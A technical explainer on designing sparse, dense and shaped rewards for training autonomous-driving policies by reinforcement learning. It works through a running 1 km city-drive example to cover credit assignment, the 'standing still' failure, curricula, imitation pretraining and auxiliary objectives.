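# Dense and sparse rewards for teaching a car to drive like a human

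## How a driving policy is trained by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule called the *reward* returns a number, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that it gets higher numbers in future. In autonomous driving, the program is a *policy*, a function (nowadays a neural network) that takes in what the car observes and outputs what the car does next. The main alternative, imitation learning, trains a policy to copy recorded human actions and needs no reward.

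Writing the reward is the difficult part. An engineer can reward the policy only for the outcome, such as arriving without a crash. This is easy to write down, but it leaves the policy without guidance for most of the drive. The engineer can instead give a small reward at every step, which provides plenty of guidance, but each term added to the reward could encourage the wrong behavior.

The running example is a car that has to drive 1 km of city street at an average of 10 m/s (36 km/h). The drive lasts 100 seconds, and the car's policy makes ten decisions a second, or 1,000 in total. The car comes to one traffic light and, further on, must pull out around a truck parked in its lane.

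### The training loop

At each step, the policy receives an observation, which might include the car's speed, the positions of nearby vehicles, the colour of the traffic light and the shape of the road. It then outputs an action, such as a steering command and an acceleration. The policy normally assigns probabilities to actions, so it can try different ones in the same situation. A simulator advances the scene by a tenth of a second, and the reward function scores the result with a single number. After a batch of these steps, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy's network to make actions that led to higher rewards more probable, and the process repeats with the updated policy.

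The sum of the rewards over a drive is the *return*. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines the quality of a policy as its expected return, which is the average return over the drives it would produce. Training is meant to increase this average.

Most algorithms use a discounted sum. They multiply each reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number just below 1, once for every step of delay, so the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With the common value γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away (just under seven seconds in the example) counts about half as much as the same reward now.

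Discounting affects driving style because a policy rewarded for arriving earns more by arriving sooner. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained such a policy with γ = 0.99 on short traffic scenes. It finished them in 38 steps on average, under four seconds, while a version also trained to stay close to recorded human driving took 64 steps. They point out that human drivers aim to arrive on time, not as quickly as possible.

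The usual learning algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It trains a second output, the critic, to predict the return from the current situation. PPO raises the probability of actions that turn out better than the critic predicted and lowers the probability of those that turn out worse. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) explains that PPO keeps this stable by dividing the new probability of an action by the old one and removing any benefit from pushing that ratio outside a narrow band, typically 10 or 20 percent either side of 1. Suppose the policy brakes behind the parked truck with probability 0.10, and braking works out well. With a 20 percent band, the update gains nothing by raising the probability past 0.12.

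So learning proceeds by small corrections and needs a great deal of experience. In its reinforcement learning stage, *DriveZero* (2026) ran 2,048 simulated worlds per process across 96 GPUs, in stretches of 110 decisions at five a second. It made 2,400 updates in about 21 hours. If each GPU ran one process, this comes to about 52 billion decisions, or 52 million repetitions of the 1 km drive.

### Where the experience comes from

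Nobody can collect that much trial and error on real roads. Policies practise in simulators, and four of these recur in the literature.

CARLA is an open-source simulator built on a game engine, with photorealistic streets, weather, cameras and laser scanners. nuPlan is a dataset of about 1,300 hours of real driving, with a simulator that starts from its scenes. Waymax, from the robotaxi company Waymo, also starts from recorded scenes but represents the world as objects such as vehicles and lanes, without camera images. PufferDrive also represents the world as objects, and its main advantage is speed.

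Simulators differ greatly in speed. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes CARLA as too slow for large-scale reinforcement learning, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) puts PufferDrive's step rate at roughly 9,000 times that of nuPlan. Cornelisse and colleagues ran PufferDrive at 390,000 steps a second on a single graphics card. The tradeoff is that PufferDrive gives the policy clean positions and sizes, as if the car's perception had already worked. The scenes in Cornelisse and colleagues' study also last only nine seconds, less than a tenth of the time the 1 km drive takes, so a reward that trains well in them has not been shown to train well over 1,000 decisions.

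The simulator also has to control the other cars. It can replay recorded human driving, or it can use a rule such as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which keeps each car in its lane and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. It can also have copies of the policy drive every vehicle, which is called *self-play*.

### The reward and the metric

The reward is the number that training maximises, and a *metric* is the number people use to judge the finished policy. The two can be the same, and Knox and colleagues recommend that the return, excluding any added hints, match the main evaluation metric where possible. They often differ because the policy also has to learn from the reward, while a metric is only needed to rank policies.

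CARLA's *Driving Score*, a typical metric, multiplies *route completion*, the percentage of the planned route the car has driven, by a penalty factor for each infraction. If the car runs the light and then stops permanently behind the truck at the 800 m mark, its route completion is 80. If the factor for a red light is 0.7, its Driving Score is 80 × 0.7 = 56. The score is available only once, at the end of the drive.

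Cornelisse and colleagues' experiment shows that a policy can satisfy its reward and still do poorly on a metric the reward leaves out. Their self-play policy, trained without human data, covered essentially the whole route in tests among replayed human drivers, and in 96.7 percent of scenes it reached its goal without a collision or leaving the road. But its position differed from the recorded human's by an average of 13.3 m along the road and 2.4 m sideways. It followed roughly the same path as the human but at a different pace, because its reward had no term for pace.

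### Sparse, dense and shaped rewards

A *sparse* reward is zero at nearly every step. In that experiment, the reward was +1 for coming within 2 m of the goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. On a successful 1 km drive, the policy would receive 999 zeros and a single 1, so it would have very little to learn from.

A *dense* reward gives informative feedback at nearly every step. For example, the policy might receive 0.001 for each metre of route covered since the last decision. At 10 m/s the car moves one metre per decision, so over a 1 km route the policy receives about 1,000 small rewards, which add up to 1.

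A *shaped* reward adds payment for behaviour that the designer thinks will help, on top of payment for the outcome itself. A bonus for staying near the centre of the lane is shaping. Passengers do not hire a car in order to be in the middle of a lane; the designer expects cars that keep to the middle to arrive safely more often. At the parked truck that expectation fails, since the car must leave the centre of its lane to get past. Knox and colleagues condense the standard textbook advice to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and ask for a thoughtful justification of any exception. (One kind, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policies unchanged.)

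Shaping and density are easy to confuse, but a shaping reward can be sparse. For example, the policy would receive a bonus for overtaking at most once on the example route.

How often a reward gives feedback (its density) is also separate from whether it rewards the right behavior (its correctness). In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that designers often use speed or distance travelled as a proxy for progress. Both are dense, but both can reward a car for driving away from its destination. Measuring distance along the planned route fixes this and is just as dense. A sparse reward can be wrong too. Abouelazm and colleagues note that a fixed collision penalty is the same for a minor low-speed bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

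### What "human-like" means, and how to measure it

Cornelisse and colleagues define a human-compatible car in practical terms, as one that blends in with human drivers. At the truck, this would mean slowing early, waiting for a gap in the oncoming traffic and passing at a moderate speed with some room to spare. A policy that speeds through a gap with centimetres to spare may never crash, but no one would call it human-like. Researchers have several measures of how much a policy's driving differs from a human's, and these measures do not agree with one another.

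A policy can be trained by penalizing collisions with replayed human drivers. The policy drives one car while every other vehicle repeats its recorded path. If the policy follows human conventions, it should fit into the gaps that the original driver used. But replayed cars do not react to the policy's car. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replayed cars behave far more aggressively than real drivers, because they hold their course under any circumstances. Traffic simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is instead too accommodating.

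A car that brakes earlier than the original human did may be hit from behind by a replayed car, which does not react. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore separately count *at-fault collisions*, in which the other vehicle is in front at impact and the tested car is moving towards it. Under this rule, a car that brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind is also not at fault. Their self-play policy without human data collided in 2.7 percent of scenes and was at fault in 2.1 percent. A good result against replayed cars does not guarantee a good result in traffic that responds. Policies that the same group trained against replayed drivers had at-fault collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of replay tests, but in 0.8 to 1.2 percent of tests in which copies of the policy drove the other cars.

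Many recorded scenes also contain hardly any interaction. On the 200 most interactive scenes in the test set, the at-fault rate of the policies with human data rose from about 0.7 percent to between 2.1 and 2.8 percent.

**Statistical similarity to recorded driving.** A collision rate can be zero for a car that never moves, so it cannot establish realism. The benchmark of Montali and colleagues, usually shortened to WOSAC, compares whole distributions of behaviour. The model under test plays out the same scene 32 times, for eight seconds at ten steps a second. The benchmark takes nine measurements:

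- linear and angular speed, and the acceleration of each
- distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and collisions
- distance to the road edge, and road departures

For each measured quantity, WOSAC builds a histogram of the simulated values and looks up how probable the recorded human's values are under that histogram. The score is a weighted average, in which collisions and road departures originally counted double. Because the histograms pool values across time, even 32 copies of the recorded drive scored only 0.722, which Montali and colleagues treat as the practical ceiling. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses WOSAC instead of nuPlan's metrics because nuPlan's metrics mostly check whether values stay within thresholds. A car can pass all of those checks while keeping a gap that no human would keep.

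The pooling hides things. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, shows that the score ignores *when* a car accelerates, and that ten collisions in one simulated run cost no more than one. A sample of 5,000 recorded scenes had collisions in 4.2 percent of trajectories and road departures in 16.3 percent. The collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, yet the benchmark rewards a policy for reproducing them. A hypothetical policy that copied the humans exactly, minus the collisions and road departures, scored 0.72 and would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. (The near match with the 0.722 ceiling is a coincidence; the weights have changed since 2023, and collisions and road departures now make up half of the score.)

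Real policies that score higher on similarity to human driving can still be less safe. In the comparison by Cornelisse and colleagues, an imitation-trained model called SMART had the best WOSAC score, 0.755, but had at-fault collisions in 1.6 percent of replay tests. A self-play policy trained with 30 minutes of human data scored 0.725 and had at-fault collisions in 0.7 percent of the tests.

**Comfort limits** are bounds on acceleration and on *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. The *epdms metrics* documentation page of Autoware, an open-source driving project, lists longitudinal limits of −4.05 to 2.40 m/s² for acceleration and 4.13 m/s³ for jerk. A car moving at 10 m/s needs about 12 m to stop when braking at 4.05 m/s², plus some extra because the jerk limit makes the braking build up over roughly a second. If the car reacts to the traffic light any later than that, it breaks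 a limit or runs the light.

Limits based on human driving catch behaviour that collision counts miss. Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, trained a policy in PufferDrive with a simple reward for reaching the goal and penalties for crashing or leaving the road. It reached its goal 98.7 percent of the time and collided in 0.5 percent of cases. But it also exceeded limits taken from the extremes of human driving on far more than a quarter of its steps. Much of its safety record came from last-second swerves that the simulator allowed but a passenger would not accept.

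Tighter limits are not always better, though. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues enforced the limits of normal driving instead of aggressive driving, the collision rate of their best method rose from 1.65 to 2.27 percent. Sometimes a car should brake hard. A car can also pass a truck with no jerk at all and still be close enough to alarm its passengers.

**People's ratings.** The obvious way to catch that last case is to ask people. An engineer at the robotaxi company Motional remarks that jerk and acceleration are easy to measure, whereas a comfortable side clearance also depends on the surroundings, such as a concrete wall next to the car. Motional says it uses experienced, trained staff to help measure comfort, though they may not react as ordinary passengers do. *Experimental Setup for the Comfort Evaluation in Automated Vehicle*, by Guo, Kedia and colleagues for the US standards institute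 NIST, describes a more controlled approach, but one limited to braking. It uses repeatable trials over a range of speeds and stopping distances to relate measured deceleration to perceived ride quality.

Passengers' ratings also leave out the cyclist beside the car and the driver behind it. They are slow to collect, and Abouelazm and colleagues doubt that user studies can scale, particularly when the passengers keep changing. No one can ask a passenger about each of 52 billion training decisions, so direct ratings are mostly useful for judging a finished policy on a limited number of drives.

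## Why rewarding only the outcome gives too little guidance

The simplest reward for the 1 km drive is +1 for arriving, −1 for crashing and 0 for everything else. An untrained policy hardly ever earns the +1, and when it does, the reward doesn't show which of its 1,000 decisions helped. Nearly all early attempts crash, so the policy can raise its return by not moving.

### The policy rarely reaches the reward

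Training starts from a network with random weights, which steers and accelerates more or less at random. If each decision has a 1 percent chance of an error that ends the drive, such as hitting a parked car, the network gets through all 1,000 decisions with probability 0.99^1000, or about one drive in 23,000.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every decision, and neither is quite true. A car already pointing at the kerb is more likely to hit it at the next decision. Errors would then cluster in some drives and leave others free of them, which makes a complete drive more likely than the calculation suggests. On the other hand, a random policy may get through 1,000 decisions without an error and still not reach its destination.

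One in 23,000 may not sound so bad for a computer. Most failed drives end after about 100 decisions, so the first success would take around 2.3 million decisions. At the 390,000 steps a second that Cornelisse and colleagues reached in PufferDrive, that is six seconds of simulation. The trouble is how quickly the number grows with the error rate:

| Chance of a drive-ending error per decision | Drives per success | Simulation time to first success |
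| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 23,000 | 6 seconds |
| 2% | 590 million | 21 hours |
| 3% | 17 trillion | 46 years |

An experiment with a real car suggests roughly which row applies. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018), a small electric car acted at random on an empty road, and the safety driver had to take over every 7.35 m on average. The researchers ended an episode if the car exceeded 10 km/h. At that speed, the car covers 7.35 m in 2.6 seconds, or 26 decisions at ten a second. That implies an error rate of nearly 4 percent, or about 2 percent at half that speed.

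Theorists study this problem with a worst case called the *combination lock*. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a version in which the learner has to pick the one correct action at every step. After a single wrong choice, it can't get back to the correct path, and the only reward comes after the last correct action. With two actions per step, random choices open a 20-step lock about once in a million attempts, and a 50-step lock about once in 10^15.

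A common exploration rule, ε-greedy, usually takes the action that has looked best so far and occasionally takes a random one. It doesn't help here, because no action looks better than any other before the first reward. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that the reward this rule loses while learning the lock grows exponentially with the *horizon*, the number of decisions between an action and the last consequence that matters.

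Methods that adjust action probabilities directly, such as PPO, have the same difficulty. *Curious Explorer* (2021) describes a chain in which one of four actions moves the agent a step forward and the other three move it a step back. When the agent explores at random, almost every attempt yields no reward, so the estimated gradient (the direction in which to change the network) is zero.

Driving is more forgiving than a combination lock, because many different sequences of steering commands lead down the same street, and a poor choice for a tenth of a second is usually recoverable. So exploration time doesn't have to grow exponentially with the horizon, although it can. The policy can also learn from the −1 for crashing before it first reaches its destination, lowering its error rate crash by crash, provided that it keeps driving.

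### One number for 1,000 decisions

Suppose the policy finally arrives and receives its +1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, weights every action in the drive by the same return. The algorithm therefore makes the good decision to wait for a gap at the truck more probable, but also a pointless twitch of the steering wheel 40 seconds earlier. Working out which earlier decisions caused a later reward is the *credit assignment* problem.

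The estimate of the gradient from one drive is

ĝ = R × (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_H)

where R is the return, H is the number of decisions, and u_t is the change to the network that would make the action at step t more probable. Over many drives, the contributions of irrelevant actions cancel out, and the average points in the right direction. In a single drive they don't cancel, and they act as noise.

If the terms are unrelated and similar in size, the variance of their sum grows in proportion to H. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives roughly this growth under stated assumptions. On the example drive, the other 999 terms would add up to noise about √999 ≈ 32 times the size of the term for pulling out at the truck. Averaging over n drives divides the noise by √n, so it takes about 1,000 drives just to bring the noise down to the size of that one term. In a nine-second scene with 90 decisions, it takes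 about 90 drives.

The true figure could be better or worse. *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) gives an upper bound on the variance, and this bound grows with the square of the horizon. The variance can grow that fast when the terms push the network in the same direction instead of partly cancelling. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, notes that the horizon alone doesn't determine how much the variance grows, because the variance also depends on how the terms are correlated and on what the algorithm subtracts from the return. A longer horizon usually makes the estimate noisier, but the designer has to measure by how much.

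PPO's critic, the output that predicts the return, reduces this noise. Once the critic has learned that a car that gets past the truck usually arrives, its prediction jumps when the car gets past, and PPO can credit the decisions just before the jump. But the critic learns from the same returns as the policy, so it can't learn that getting past the truck raises the expected return until the car has arrived a fair number of times.

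The designer can also reduce the noise by lowering the discount factor γ. Discounting limits the *effective horizon* to roughly 1/(1 − γ) decisions, which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Rewards far beyond this horizon count for little, so their randomness adds little noise.

The +1 at the end of the drive is one of those distant rewards. At the start of the drive, its discounted value is 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004 with γ = 0.99 and about 0.37 with γ = 0.999. (The first value equals the survival probability above only because both calculations multiply 0.99 by itself 1,000 times.) The larger γ lets the final reward influence early decisions, but it also exposes them to the noise of everything that happens in between.

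*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) splits the variance of the gradient into a part inherent to the task and a part due to imperfect credit assignment. It suggests that the discount factor γ sets only an upper limit on the horizon, and that the relevant horizon is the delay between a reward and the actions the policy is currently learning. A policy learning to stay off the kerb gets feedback within a second or so, whatever the value of γ. If it then learns to change lanes well before the truck, the benefit takes much longer to arrive. Credit assignment may therefore get harder as the policy improves.

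### Why standing still can win

A parked car neither arrives nor crashes, so its return is 0 if the simulator ends the drive after a time limit without a penalty. A policy with a 1 percent error rate crashes on nearly every drive, so its undiscounted return averages almost −1. The easiest way for training to raise that return is to make the car brake. Once the policy has learned to stay put, its drives no longer end in arrivals or crashes, so training has little basis for changing it.

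Without discounting, the policy must arrive on more than half of its drives before driving gives a higher return than staying parked. Discounting raises that threshold, because a crash can happen early in the drive while arrival always comes at the end. If the risk of crashing is the same at every decision, then with γ = 0.999 the policy must arrive on about 64 percent of its drives. With γ = 0.99, it must crash less than once in about 2,300 drives, so a policy that crashed once in 1,000 would get a higher return by staying parked.

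The same thing can happen partway through the drive. Suppose the truck is at the 800 m mark, so the car is 200 decisions from its destination. With γ = 0.99, the +1 is worth 0.13 at that point, while a crash one second after pulling out is worth −0.90. Pulling out beats waiting forever only if the car crashes in fewer than 13 percent of attempts. A policy that hasn't yet learned to judge gaps will probably crash more often than that, so it learns to stay behind the truck.

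Without the +1, standing still is optimal from the start. In *DriveMind*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025) tested a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise in CARLA, as a baseline for their own method. They trained one policy with PPO and another with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a different reinforcement learning algorithm. The PPO policy averaged 0.43 km/h and covered about 15 m per episode, while the SAC policy averaged 0.37 km/h and covered about 5 m. Neither completed a drive. The simulator ended an episode if the car stayed below 1 km/h for 90 seconds, but the reward didn't penalize this. An episode that ended this way had a return of 0, the highest this reward allows.

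More frequent feedback doesn't necessarily fix this. In the same comparison, a reward called LORD used a model that matches images with text to penalise the policy at every step according to how much the scene resembled a description of a collision. This reward was dense, but it didn't reward the car for moving, and the car averaged only 0.17 km/h. Adding a bonus for speed raised the average to 18.9 km/h, and the car reached its destination without a collision in 67 percent of episodes.

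Two other baselines are harder to explain. One reward encouraged distance along the route and overtaking, and penalized collisions and leaving the road, but the car still averaged only 1.25 km/h. Rewarding progress is therefore not always enough. Another reward, as Wasif and colleagues write it, gives a constant 0.1 per step minus penalties for acceleration and collisions. A parked car should do best under that formula, yet the SAC policy trained with it averaged 17.7 km/h. Perhaps the written formula is incomplete. Each policy also trained for only about a million simulator steps, which is very few by current standards. The penalty-only result is still convincing because it follows directly from the reward and also appears in the measurements.

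### Where simple rewards worked early

In 2018, Kendall and colleagues trained a real car to follow a lane, starting from a randomly initialised policy. The policy's inputs were images from a single camera and the car's speed and steering angle. The reward was the car's forward speed, and each episode ended when the safety driver took over. With a second network compressing the camera images, the policy learned to drive 250 m of private road without intervention after 11 training episodes, which took 15 minutes. Without the compression, training took 35 episodes and 37 minutes, and the safety driver had to intervene once in the test. A car that drove straight at constant speed needed 11 interventions over the same distance.

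This reward is dense in the sense used here, although the researchers call it sparse, because the car receives it at every step at which it moves forward. It avoids all three problems. An untrained policy gets some reward in its first metre, so it doesn't have to complete the route by luck. A steering error leads to an intervention within a few seconds, which makes credit assignment easy. Kendall and colleagues could therefore use γ = 0.9, under which a reward 22 steps away counts about a tenth as much as one now. The full 250 m takes at least 90 seconds at 10 km/h, but keeping to the lane requires looking only a few seconds ahead. A parked car gets a return of 0, the lowest possible here.

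The road was also empty. When another driver wanted to use it, the researchers could undo the episode and restore the policy to its earlier state. On an empty road, the right steering angle depends almost entirely on the shape of the road, but at the parked truck it also depends on oncoming traffic. The same decision to pull out can succeed if an oncoming driver brakes and cause a head-on collision if they don't. The return then varies for reasons the policy doesn't control, which makes the gradient estimate even noisier.

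In traffic, the best action is sometimes to stop. Under a reward for forward speed, a car that waits for a gap receives less reward while it waits and benefits only after it gets past. In self-play, the other cars are learning too. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that these cars behave almost randomly at first and become steadily more competent. A gap that was dangerous early in training may be safe later, so the policy has to revise what it has learned.

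Kendall and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't guide the car to a particular destination and that the policy might avoid difficult manoeuvres. They also expect learning to slow as the policy improves, because interventions become rarer and provide less information.

Truly sparse rewards can work in traffic if the drives are short. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) gave +1 for coming within 2 m of a goal and −0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. Their scenes came from recorded traffic and lasted nine seconds, or 91 steps. After a day of training on one graphics card, with about 2 billion steps of experience, 99.8 percent of the simulated vehicles reached their goals in unseen scenes. Excluding the many vehicles that began right next to their goals, the figure was 99.4 percent.

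Short scenes make it easier to learn from a reward given only at the end. A policy with a 1 percent chance of error at each decision gets through all 91 decisions without a mistake 40 percent of the time. Even with a 4 percent chance, it does so about once in 40 attempts. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the final reward is still worth 40 percent of its full value at the start of the scene.

The set-up also made exploration easier. A collision reduced a vehicle's reward but didn't end its episode, so the vehicle could hit something, carry on and still reach its goal. The researchers excluded vehicles that started within 2 m of their goals from training, but some of the remaining vehicles started much closer to their goals than others. A policy that could barely drive could reach the nearest goals, and that experience helped it learn to reach the others.

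Even without traffic, rewarding only the outcome gives too little guidance. In *Goal-constrained Sparse Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Driving*, Agarwal, de Beaucorps and de Charette (2021) used CARLA roads with no other vehicles, and the only reward was +1 for reaching a goal. They still started training with goals only 1 m away and moved them further out as the policy improved.

Even in the nine-second scenes of the 2025 study, Cornelisse and colleagues found more collisions and road departures when goals were far away, as vehicles tried to squeeze past others before time ran out. Crowded scenes and intersections also caused more collisions. Overall, the vehicles crashed roughly once every 30 minutes of driving, even though the scenes had no traffic lights, pedestrians or cyclists. At that rate, about one in 18 of the 100-second example drives would end in a crash.

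## Helping the learner while keeping the outcome reward

The engineer can keep a sparse reward unchanged and help the policy in other ways, such as starting with shorter drives, giving it examples of human driving, or using detailed scene data from the simulator without adding to the return. Some of this help is gone by the end of training, but the rest stays and changes what the policy learns, even though the reward is the same.

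### Moving the goal

A *curriculum* is a series of training tasks that get harder as the learner improves. In driving, the simplest measure of difficulty is distance. A policy with a 2 percent chance of a drive-ending error per decision almost never completes the 1 km drive. But it gets through the 10 decisions needed to drive 10 m 82 percent of the time, so it can learn from a goal 10 m away. Once its error rate falls to 0.2 percent, it gets through 100 decisions just as often, and the goal can move to 100 m.

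In their experiment on empty roads, Agarwal and colleagues moved the goal 1 m further away after each success and 1 m closer after each failure, and stopped training when the goal was 100 m away. To earn the +1, the car had to pass within 1 m of the goal, pointing within 15 degrees of the road's direction. The time limit grew with the distance, from 10 to 40 seconds. They trained separate policies for driving straight, turning left and turning right, and a navigation system switched between them. All three reached 100 m in fewer than 600 episodes, which took about eight hours on one graphics card. A single policy for all three tasks stopped improving at around 40 m.

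On unseen roads, the policies reached goals 100 m away in 82 percent of runs and goals 300 m away, three times the longest training distance, in 41 percent. These results depended heavily on the details of the curriculum. When the researchers didn't move the goal back after failures, success at 100 m fell to 2 percent, probably because a policy that reached a new distance by luck then faced a goal it couldn't reach again. With a fixed time limit, success at 100 m was zero. Moving the goal in 2 m steps raised success at 100 m to 91 percent but lowered it at 300 m to 7 percent.

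The resulting driving wasn't very human-like. The cars averaged 10.5 km/h, barely above the 9 km/h they needed to beat the time limit, and they cut corners in ways that broke traffic rules. The study didn't include a policy trained with a dense reward, so it doesn't show which kind of reward works better.

A theoretical result suggests why curricula matter so much for sparse rewards. In *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed a learner that only has to find one number. With a dense reward, the learning time grows with the logarithm of the starting distance from the target, so a curriculum barely helps. With a sparse reward, it grows roughly exponentially with the square of that distance. By their formula, learning takes roughly 100,000 times as long when the learner starts six target widths away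 instead of three.

Vastola and colleagues then added a penalty for effort, so the learner can also settle on doing nothing, like the car that stays parked. A good curriculum steers the learner away from this outcome. But their learner takes only one action per episode, so the model leaves out credit assignment, and its numbers don't carry over to driving.

An engineer can also apply a curriculum to the penalties. *MILER* (2026) starts with weak penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and rough driving, and raises them to full strength over the first 2 percent of training so that the policy doesn't settle on standing still. The same idea would help with the reward in the example. With a crash penalty of 1, driving gives a higher undiscounted return than parking once the car arrives on 50 percent of its drives. With a penalty of 0.1, that threshold falls to 9 percent.

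Later curricula mostly choose scenarios automatically. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) traces a shift from hand-set stages, such as rising traffic density, to methods that adapt the mix of scenarios during training. In *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (2025), for example, a program generates random scenarios and then edits them into variations with equal or slightly higher learning potential.

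Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far, using recorded traffic, in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*. They trained policies by self-play, with sparse rewards for reaching a goal and sparse penalties for colliding or leaving the road. One of several rules they tried for choosing scenes scores each scene by p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of cars that reach their goals. The score is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for scenes in which every car succeeds or every car fails.

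With 1,000 training scenes, the curriculum reached 99 percent success on unseen scenes a billion steps earlier than random selection and cut training time by 77 percent. Random selection eventually reached 99 percent too, so the curriculum wasn't necessary to reach that level in these short scenes.

Koprulu and colleagues tried favouring scenes in which the policy's path differed most from the human's. This sped up training but didn't make the driving more human-like, because it changed which scenes the policy practised on, not what it was rewarded for.

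Curricula may also help when the reward is dense. *CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) lengthened CARLA routes over five stages while changing the weights of a dense reward. The policy reached its goal in all 20 test episodes on the longest routes (100 to 150 m). Without either schedule, success fell to 55 percent. However, this approach gives up the simple outcome reward, and the engineer has to choose a set of weights for every stage.

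### Starting from human driving

If recordings of human drivers are available, the engineer can first train the policy to imitate them and then switch to the reward, so the policy doesn't have to learn to drive through random trial and error. Pretraining changes the starting point of reinforcement learning but not its objective. A pretrained policy with a 0.1 percent chance of error per decision would complete the 1 km drive 37 percent of the time, which is often enough to learn from the outcome reward.

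But 37 percent is still below the 50 percent at which driving starts to earn more than parking. This policy's average return would be about −0.26, so it could raise its return by learning to stand still. One remedy is to continue imitation learning during reinforcement learning.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used a reward for safety alone. The collision part was min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, so it was 0 at 1 m or more and fell to −1 at contact. The off-road part was similarly 0 when the car was at least 1 m inside the road edge and fell to −2 when it was 1 m outside.

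The reward is therefore never positive, and as with the collision-only reward in CARLA, a parked car can get the highest possible return, provided it has a metre of clearance on all sides. Parking still carried some risk in the simulator, because the other cars replayed recorded paths and could drive into a stopped car. This may partly explain why policies trained on this reward alone still covered 71 to 78 percent of the distance the human drivers did.

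Lu and colleagues added imitation directly to the training objective:

maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] + λ E[log π(a | s)]

The first term is the expected return. The second is an average over recorded human decisions, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to the human's action a in situation s, and λ sets the weight of imitation. If a recorded driver pulled out around a truck, the second term makes pulling out more probable even if the policy has never reached a destination. Each recorded decision provides its own target, so this term has no credit assignment problem. In situations that the recordings don't cover, the policy learns mostly from the reward.

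The training data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. The table gives results for policies trained on the 10 percent of segments that a separate model rated most likely to end in a collision or near miss. A failure is a collision or road departure, and progress is measured relative to the human driver's.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
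| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation from recordings | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation in simulation (MGAIL) | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Reward and imitation | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combination had 38 percent fewer failures than the better of the two imitation methods. Over all segments, it was no safer than MGAIL and made less progress. Imitation therefore restored only some of the missing progress. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much more without greatly affecting safety, but a large one made the results worse.

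The researchers examined 40 failures of the combined method. In 15 of them, the policy's car departed from the recording and a replayed car then hit it. The same thing happened in 6 of 40 failures for MGAIL. Some of the combined method's failures may therefore come from the simulator.

This reward isn't strictly sparse, because it starts penalizing the policy 1 m before contact. With a plain −1 for each safety event and 0 otherwise, the policy had more safety events. The imitation term also has a drawback. As long as λ is above zero, the policy that best satisfies the combined objective isn't necessarily the one with the highest return, though that may be welcome in a method meant to produce human-like driving.

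### Extra training objectives

The learner can tell from a collision penalty that something went wrong, but not what the car should have done instead. An engineer often knows at least which way the behavior should change. For example, if the car hit something ahead, it should probably have been going slower.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, built this knowledge into training without adding it to the reward. They first trained a policy to imitate 2,000 hours of human driving from camera images. They then alternated four steps of reinforcement learning, run in photorealistic reconstructions of real streets, with one step of imitation. The reward penalized four events: hitting a moving object, hitting a fixed one, straying too far from the human driver's path and pointing too far from its direction. Each of these events also ended the episode.

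This reward also gives a parked car little incentive to move. It measures the car's distance from the nearest point on the human's path, not from where the human was at that moment, so a car standing still on the path has a distance of zero. The car again has to learn to move forward from imitation.

Suppose the car keeps its speed and hits the vehicle in front. PPO makes keeping that speed less probable, but it can't learn from the collision alone which alternative would have been better. RAD's *auxiliary objective*, an extra quantity that training optimises alongside the return, shifts probability from all the faster actions to all the slower ones. If the car is hit from behind, it shifts probability towards the faster ones. Similar objectives shift the steering away from fixed obstacles and back towards the human's path.

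The collision objective for moving objects is

Â × f × (P(slower) − P(faster))

where f is +1 for a collision ahead and −1 for one behind. The factor Â is the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better or worse things went than the critic predicted. (Taken literally, maximising this after a collision would push the policy the wrong way, because Â is then negative. Presumably the code uses the opposite sign.)

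The auxiliary objective provides denser guidance without changing the return, by teaching the policy about many actions at once, including ones it didn't try. An extra reward for slowing down would change the return. The critic would learn to predict this bonus, and the policy could collect it by braking where there was no danger.

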